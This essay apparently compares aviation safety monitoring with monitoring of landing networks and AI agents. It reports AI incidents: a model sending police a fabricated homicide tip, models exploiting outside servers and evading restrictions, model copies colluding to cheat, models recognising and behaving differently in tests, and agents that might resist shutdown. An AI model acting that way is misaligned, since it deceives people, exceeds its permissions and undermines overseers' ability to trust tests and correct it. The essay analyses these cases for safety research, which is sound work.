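In October 2026, Anthropic reported several unintended actions by its models on real websites. In the most widely reported case, the company had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model submitted a made-up tip, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

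Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model was instructed not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but nothing ruled out sending forms. The list covered only the dangers its writers had thought of. A certification analysis has the same weakness when it omits a way for a gear to fail. Blocking the model from sending any form to an outside website would have prevented the tip, but it would also have stopped many harmless tasks.

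The police received the tip on 18 July, marked it as spam and did not investigate it. Their filter, rather than any monitor at Anthropic, therefore limited the harm. Anthropic told them about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable"; the dates put it at 81 days. A review after the event could not have stopped the tip, but a prompt one could have let Anthropic warn the police sooner and correct the instructions before further runs.

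The same report described models that exploited software flaws on outside servers and got around restrictions to reach paid data. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. That is a sensible response to a monitor that has missed faults, similar to an airline returning to manual inspection.

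AISI had a similar experience. In August it reported that AI agents in one of its own security tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. By 1 October it could resume most of the paused tests, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

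### Duties to monitor and report

Both organisations published their own failures, which helps others avoid them. But a system that relies on voluntary publication will miss incidents at less open organisations.

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them and within 10 if someone has died. Because the deadlines run from when the supplier becomes aware, a supplier with poor monitoring could take months to discover an incident and still report it on time.

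The Act's original timetable applied these duties from August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to AI built into certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A supplier has to check which timetable is in force before relying on either. Separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, including tracking and reporting serious incidents, have applied since August 2025. Aircraft mostly fall outside the Act's direct requirements and remain under EASA's rules.

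### When a model recognises a test

A bearing sheds the same amount of metal whether or not a mechanic is about to check the oil, but some AI models recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. AISI concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

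Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.01% of the tasks it identifies as tests and in 1% of other tasks. If it identifies 90% of tests, it will misbehave in about 0.11% of all tests. Evaluators who run 1,000 tests will see about one case of misbehaviour, instead of the ten they would see if the model identified none. Running 10,000 tests will make their estimate more precise but will not move it closer to 1%.

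The 96% figure does not by itself show an effect this large. A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behaviour, and if it suspects a test just as often in ordinary use, it may behave the same way in both settings. Evaluators would need to compare its behaviour with and without the suspicion.

Anthropic has already discounted some test results for this reason. The software developer Simon Willison quotes its assessment of Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that later sent the false tip. In tests of extreme situations, including one that gave it an opportunity to attempt a murder, the model often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic chose not to publish the full results because it did not trust them to represent the model's real behaviour.

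The opposite mistake is also dangerous. Anthropic's models attacked real systems after being told that they were in a simulation. Anthropic later edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the situation was real and gave it to Claude Mythos 5 again. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions, so its belief that it was in a simulation cannot fully explain what it did. Anthropic adds that the models kept to their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop and never tried to hide evidence.

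Records of ordinary use are valuable because they show what a model does with real tasks, whether or not it treats them as tests. Unlike other evidence, they arrive only after the model has had a chance to do harm, so developers cannot use them to decide on the first release.

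## The argument from aircraft to learned components

In-service monitoring helps keep aircraft parts safe, so it might do the same for learned components. That conclusion depends on six premises. The table shows how far each holds for an aircraft part such as a bearing, for a network that finds runways in camera images, and for a general-purpose agent (a language model that takes actions such as running code or sending messages).

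| Premise | Aircraft part | Landing network | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A measurable change precedes failure | Usually | Only when conditions drift | Sometimes |
| 2. The measurement is independent of the component | Mostly | Partly | Weakly |
| 3. People record, share and correctly judge failures across all copies | Mostly, but judgement can fail | Not yet, but they could | Not yet, and judging is hard |
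| 4. A safe action is available when an alert comes | Nearly always on the ground, less often in flight | Depends on the stage of landing | Only before it does something irreversible |
| 5. The component stays the same between inspections | Nearly, because it changes slowly | Yes, until an update | The weights do, but little else does |
| 6. The component does not behave differently when inspected | Yes | Yes, unless someone planted a trigger | No |

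The argument needs all six. An early and accurate warning is useless, for example, if nobody can do anything safe about it.

### Two supporters and a critic

In *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, Higgins (2025) compares today's AI companies with those in early aviation, which each worked on safety alone and mostly reacted to accidents. In 1997, industry, labour and US government organisations formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. They agreed that airlines would not compete on safety and began looking for hazards in shared data. Higgins, who teaches aviation at the University of North Dakota, wants a similar team for AI but does not present it as a complete solution.

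In *AI Alignment is the Default*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker argues that there is no grand theory of why aircraft crash. Engineers fix one cause at a time, test for others, build in redundancy and watch for deviations. He expects AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people want, to progress the same way. He therefore opposes *AI 2040*, a proposal to pause development at a high level of capability and use AI to research alignment, and points out that theorists of the 2000s failed to anticipate machine learning. But one reader replied under the essay that the pause would begin once capable systems existed, so researchers could study them directly.

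Scott Alexander answers Decker with a story in Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker in Hell*. Demons enslave a man and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, until he stops doing both. They then plan to make millions of copies of him, stronger than the demons themselves, and to keep correcting problems as they arise. The demons can learn little from the man's good record, because he behaves well only while they can punish him. To show that AI can resemble the captive more than an aircraft, Alexander cites an incident in which copies of an OpenAI model under test cooperated to cheat and attacked another company.

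In the story, the captive already wants to escape, but the dispute is about whether training gives AI systems such wants. Alexander acknowledges research suggesting that bad behaviour learned in one kind of training does not immediately spread to other settings. He places AI between aircraft and people, which is enough for his purpose, but Decker's argument works only if AI is close to the aircraft end of that range.

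### Warning before failure

The premise that parts give warning before they fail only has to hold for the parts that airlines leave in service until they show damage. If any other part gives no warning that mechanics can use, the airline can replace it at a fixed age or the designer can add a backup.

A frozen network does not wear, so strictly speaking it has no warning interval. A supporter of the comparison can reply that small errors across the fleet may reveal a fault before it causes a large one. In Higgins's example from ordinary flying, analysts can see from flight data that approaches to a runway are getting too fast or badly aligned before anyone has an accident there.

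Suppose in 100,000 landings a network's estimate of the aircraft's position is wrong by more than 5 metres 1,000 times, by more than 10 metres 100 times and by more than 20 metres 10 times. Each doubling of the error makes it ten times rarer, so the trend predicts an error of more than 80 metres about once in a million landings. The prediction fails if large errors have a different cause from small ones. For example, a network that picks the wrong one of two parallel runways may go from no error to an error of 200 metres.

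Agents also produce many small failures that developers can study, such as working around a minor restriction. But an agent that gets a new tool or permission can take a serious action without any earlier deterioration. For both kinds of learned component, monitoring can warn of gradual trends but not of every rare input or new opportunity.

### A measurement the component cannot spoil

A bearing cannot affect how a laboratory reads its oil sample, although hot oil may damage both the bearing and a sensor that monitors it. When a neural network estimates an aircraft's position from camera images during landing, its estimate can be checked against satellite navigation, which does not use those images. The check is less independent if it relies on the network's own estimate of its uncertainty.

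Critical systems traditionally require near-complete understanding of how their components behave. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider this infeasible for AI. They propose trusting the learned parts as little as possible and guarding them with layers of simpler systems, some conventionally engineered. Their later paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), describes a range from systems in which "AI just does perception" to ones where "AI does everything". Guards become harder to build as the AI does more, and even a guard for perception may need AI of its own.

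A guard that uses AI may share the faults of the system it guards. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 1 task in 1,000, and a second model checks its work. If the second model misses 10% of the harmful cases whatever their cause, harm gets through in 1 task in 10,000. If it shares the fault behind half the cases and misses all of those, plus 10% of the rest, harm gets through in about 1 task in 1,800.

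Decker accepts AI systems monitoring one another without anyone understanding their inner workings, and compares this to programmers not reading machine code. The comparison is weak, because a compiler produces machine code by written rules that other people can check. Bloomfield and Rushby give a better reply, noting that ordinary software can check some answers that only AI could find. For example, a simple program can confirm that a delivery schedule breaks no rules, even if finding the schedule took a neural network. Developers can also keep an agent's activity log where the agent cannot alter it. Engineering can therefore make the premise true for tasks with checkable results, but not where judging the result takes as much skill as producing it.

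### Learning from every copy

Before UPS Flight 2976 lost its engine, operators had reported nearly all the known bearing failures to Boeing or the FAA, but the people who reviewed the reports misjudged the danger. Aviation's reporting system is still far ahead of AI's.

Failures in the neural networks used for landing should be easier to learn from than failures in bearings. Every copy of a network has the same weights, so a failure on one aircraft is evidence about every aircraft that uses it, and engineers can rerun the network on the saved pictures. They only need an agreement to share the data.

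For general-purpose AI, Higgins suggests a button that would send unsafe answers to both the company and a shared safety organisation. If 1 in 10,000 of a service's 100 million users pressed it each week, the organisation would get 10,000 reports a week, whereas Boeing sends the FAA about 4,000 a year. Handling that many reports would be harder than collecting them.

People who expect punishment may not report incidents. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis therefore wants incident reporting under the EU's AI Act to follow aviation by separating reports from liability and establishing independent investigators. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) instead concludes from aviation that AI needs strong liability rules, along with thorough documentation and outside validation. The two proposals are compatible, because a law can make a company pay for harm and still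 bar the use of its voluntary report as evidence against it.

Independent investigation would address one weakness in the MD-11 case, where Boeing judged failures of a part it was responsible for. According to MIT News' *Stratospheric safety standards*, MIT professors Marzyeh Ghassemi and Julie Shah began discussing aviation as a model for medicine in 2023, and the resulting paper proposes an independent body, similar to the NTSB, to audit health AI that malfunctions.

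Investigators first need to agree that something has failed. Everyone can see that a bearing has broken, but Bloomfield and Rushby find that correctness is hard even to specify for much of an agent's work. Regulators could begin with a short list of clear failures, such as breaking into a computer, deleting data without permission or reporting unfinished work as done. Investigators could then largely agree on those cases, though subtler failures would remain a matter of opinion.

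### Something safe to do

On the ground, an airline can replace a suspect part or keep the aircraft from flying. In flight, an airliner can shut down one engine and land on the other, but the crew of a Super Puma could do nothing about a gear that was already breaking up. A landing network's backup also works only at certain moments, because an aircraft that can climb away during the approach may be unable to once it is braking.

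Stopping an agent prevents further harm but does not undo the harm it has already done. Designers can make more actions safe by holding payments for an hour or by letting the agent work on a copy of a database. They can also keep people trained to take over.

Whoever has to decide may still be reluctant to switch off a model that thousands of companies rely on, because doing so interrupts them all at once. Regulators can accept such disruption, as they did when inspections of the geared turbofan kept hundreds of airliners on the ground. But unlike a grounded aircraft, a sufficiently capable agent might copy itself elsewhere or resist being switched off, and the safe action would then be unavailable when people needed it. For agents that cannot do either, good design can ensure that a safe action is available.

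### A part that stays the same

Bearings wear, but the premise requires only that the result of one inspection remain a fair guide until the next.

Monitoring works for a bearing because the bearing changes slowly and those changes give warning of failure. A network with frozen weights is more stable than any metal part, but because it doesn't change, it gives no sign of approaching failure. Its surroundings can still change quickly, so engineers have to inspect the data it receives as well as the network.

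An agent's weights may also be frozen, but its instructions, tools, stored notes and the web pages it reads can change every day, and its developer may replace the whole model after a few months. Customers could insist on fixed versions and repeat their tests after every change, as airlines do with approved configurations, but they would wait longer for improvements, including security fixes. Whether an agent stays the same therefore depends mostly on rules and on what customers will pay for.

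### A part that cannot recognise the inspection

When a metal part passes its bench test but fails again in flight, engineers can make the test more like a flight. The same remedy suits a neural network used for landing, because training normally doesn't teach it to treat test images differently from real ones, although someone could have planted a hidden trigger.

Realistic tests help less with agents, some of which already write that they are probably being tested. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that training may make the problem worse. Developers reward models for passing tests, including some that no model can pass honestly, and penalise the cheating they catch, so a model earns the most reward by cheating without getting caught.

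Suppose training has left a model with 100 bad habits, 90 of which appear in tests. If the developers train away those 90, the tests will find no bad habits, but the 10 they cannot detect will remain. The model is safer than before, but a clean test result is much weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

Decker sees no categorical difference between training a model to write code and training it not to kill people, and thinks an aligned AI is simply a capable one. A reader objected that developers cannot tell whether training has changed a model's goals or only taught it what they expect to see. The code example also favours Decker, because developers can check whether a program runs but have no such test for good intentions.

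His best reply is that overseers can inspect an AI's inner workings, which no ruler has ever been able to do with his subjects. If developers could reliably read a model's intentions from its internal signals, it would hardly matter whether the model recognised a test. They cannot do this with current agents, and it may take a scientific advance to make it possible. Present methods are much better at finding patterns that researchers already know about than at finding unknown ones.

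### How much of the credit belongs to monitoring

A component could meet all six premises and still be dangerous. A monitor that catches 90% of failures cuts any component's rate of dangerous failures tenfold. A part that would fail dangerously once per 100 million hours then does so once per billion, but a network that would do so once per 1,000 hours still does so once per 10,000. Monitoring multiplies the reliability that the design provides, so the argument needs a seventh premise, that the component is already reliable enough for monitoring to bring its failure rate down to an acceptable level.

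Critics can therefore object that aviation owes its record mainly to design, redundancy and certification. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that testing is never enough, and that engineers must also understand how a system works and how it can fail, and be able to explain why it meets its safety requirements. They want engineers to concentrate on "systems that Use AI Safely" instead of trying to align opaque models. In Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety*, the engineer Mykel Kochenderfer complains that AI developers have given relatively little attention to rigorous evaluation before deployment.

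Aviation does not yet have a finished model for certifying AI either. According to *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation* (2025), technical safety standards for AI were "only just emerging", and the bodies that write them had concentrated on less critical uses, including predictive maintenance.

The sociologist John Downer doubts that certification explains aviation's safety record. No practical test can show that a critical system fails less than once per billion hours, so engineers test its parts and multiply their failure rates. This calculation assumes that redundant parts fail independently. Downer (2009) argues in *When Failure is an Option* that this reasoning predicts failures imperfectly. For example, birds fly in flocks, so an aircraft that hits one bird may hit several and lose both engines.

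Airliners are nevertheless about as reliable as regulators predict. Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that this is because new airliners differ so little from earlier ones. Manufacturers adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials only after military aircraft had used them for decades. Regulators in effect judge a new airliner by the record of earlier ones, and the lessons from old failures still apply.

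Downer's test case is Concorde, a radically new design. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights with one fatal crash, a rate he considers at least ten times worse than that of conventional airliners. One crash is weak evidence of a high crash rate, since an aircraft that averaged one crash per million flights would still have about a 5% chance of crashing within 50,000. The broader point does not depend on Concorde, because engineers clearly know less about a design that does not closely resemble others.

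This account gives service experience more credit than the design objection does, but it undermines Decker on another point. Decker writes that if someone invented flying saucers, engineers would make them safe by testing them and patching their problems. Downer would expect the engineers to start almost from the beginning and to learn many of their lessons from crashes.

Downer also argues that aviation's success did not carry over to nuclear power. In 2011 the world had only about 400 reactors, and they differed so much that experts could dismiss an accident at one as irrelevant to the rest. AI models resemble aircraft in that copies of one model are identical and accumulate operating experience extremely fast, but successive models can differ a great deal, as reactors do.

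A model that handles 100 million conversations a day will have handled 18 billion in six months. If none causes an obvious catastrophe, the 3/n bound puts the rate of such catastrophes below one per 6 billion conversations, which is far more evidence than Concorde supplied. But the bound covers only harms that people would notice and situations that have already arisen. When the developer releases a successor, nobody has a good way to measure how much of the record still applies.

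### What engineering and rules could change

Governments could require companies to report failures to independent investigators, and customers could insist on versions that stay fixed. For many tasks, engineers can provide backups, reversible actions and separate measurements. These premises are false today mainly because nobody has yet paid for such measures.

A frozen network, like ordinary software, gives no warning before a rare failure because it does not wear gradually. Engineers can reduce the number of surprises by restricting the conditions in which the network operates, but they cannot change that property. An agent can recognise tests because it can work out what situation it is in, which is also part of what makes it useful. Developers may learn to stop that ability from affecting the agent's behaviour, but they are unlikely to remove it.

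For a landing network, the argument supports the limited conclusion that monitoring can make a well-designed network with a good backup safer but cannot replace the design work. For a general-purpose agent, the argument fails at the sixth premise, which also weakens the evidence for the other premises. If an agent behaves differently when observed, both its record of small failures and any test of how well a monitor catches them may be misleading.

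### A braking controller with a serial number

Suppose an airline has 200 aircraft that each land five times a day, and a learned controller sets the brake pressure after touchdown. The controller learned from recorded landings how to stop the aircraft quickly without locking the wheels. The maintenance department treats it like a hydraulic valve, so it gives each unit a serial number and inspects it every 1,000 landings, or about every 200 days.

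At the inspection, a mechanic feeds the unit the sensor readings from 500 old landings and compares its commands with those it gave on delivery. If the weights are frozen, the commands should match exactly, and any difference points to a damaged processor or memory. The inspection is excellent for finding such damage, but the mechanic learns nothing new about the weights. A unit that was bad at braking in slush when it was delivered will pass every inspection, because its commands haven't changed.

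To find that fault, the airline has to measure real landings. An aircraft braking from speed v at a steady deceleration a needs a distance of:

d = v²/(2a)

An aircraft braking from 60 metres per second at 3 metres per second squared stops in 600 metres. If 1,000 metres of runway remain, functional failure occurs when deceleration falls below 1.8 metres per second squared. The airline could define a potential failure as deceleration 15% below what a physical model predicts for the aircraft's weight and the state of the runway. In this case the aircraft would stop in 706 metres, which is longer than predicted but still safe.

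Motion sensors can measure deceleration without using the controller, but it is harder to estimate how slippery the runway was. If the airline estimates that from how well the aircraft braked, it will mistake a bad controller for a slippery runway and get no alert.

The inspection interval also needs rethinking. If 1 landing in 500 is in slush, a single aircraft lands in slush about once every 100 days, while the fleet does so twice a day on average. The airline will learn much more from reviewing all its landings weekly than from inspecting each unit every 1,000 landings.

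After a poor stop, engineers can replay the saved readings on a second unit. If the second unit gives different commands, one of the two is damaged, and replacing it is an ordinary repair. If the commands are the same, the cause may be a worn brake, a bad sensor or the learned weights. When the weights are at fault, every spare has the same fault, so engineers have to install a different version.

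Airlines have already done this with conventional software. In 2025, an Airbus A320 briefly pitched down without a command from the pilots. Airbus (2025) found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. According to EASA (2026), an emergency directive barred version L104 of a flight-control computer and required version L103+ instead. About 6,000 aircraft needed a fix, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). For newer aircraft, this essentially meant reversing a recent software update, which took a few hours at most. Older aircraft needed new hardware.

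The directive told airlines to "replace or modify" each affected computer. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (2025), Peter Ladkin, a specialist in the safety of computer systems, wrote at the time that he could not tell from this wording whether the fault lay in the hardware or the software. A directive for a learned controller would have to identify the weights as precisely as the hardware that stores them.

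The airline with the braking fault could go back to an earlier version, but that version may have learned from the same landings and have the same weakness in slush. A conventional controller with written rules is a better spare, because it is less likely to share the fault. Until one is available, the airline can stop landing on slushy runways.

A retrained version starts without a service record. To show that it fails dangerously less than once in a million landings, the airline would need 3 million landings without such a failure, which would take its own fleet more than eight years. If airlines with 6,000 similar aircraft pooled their records, they would need 100 days. A developer that updated the controller every two months would replace each version before the pooled fleets reached 3 million landings.
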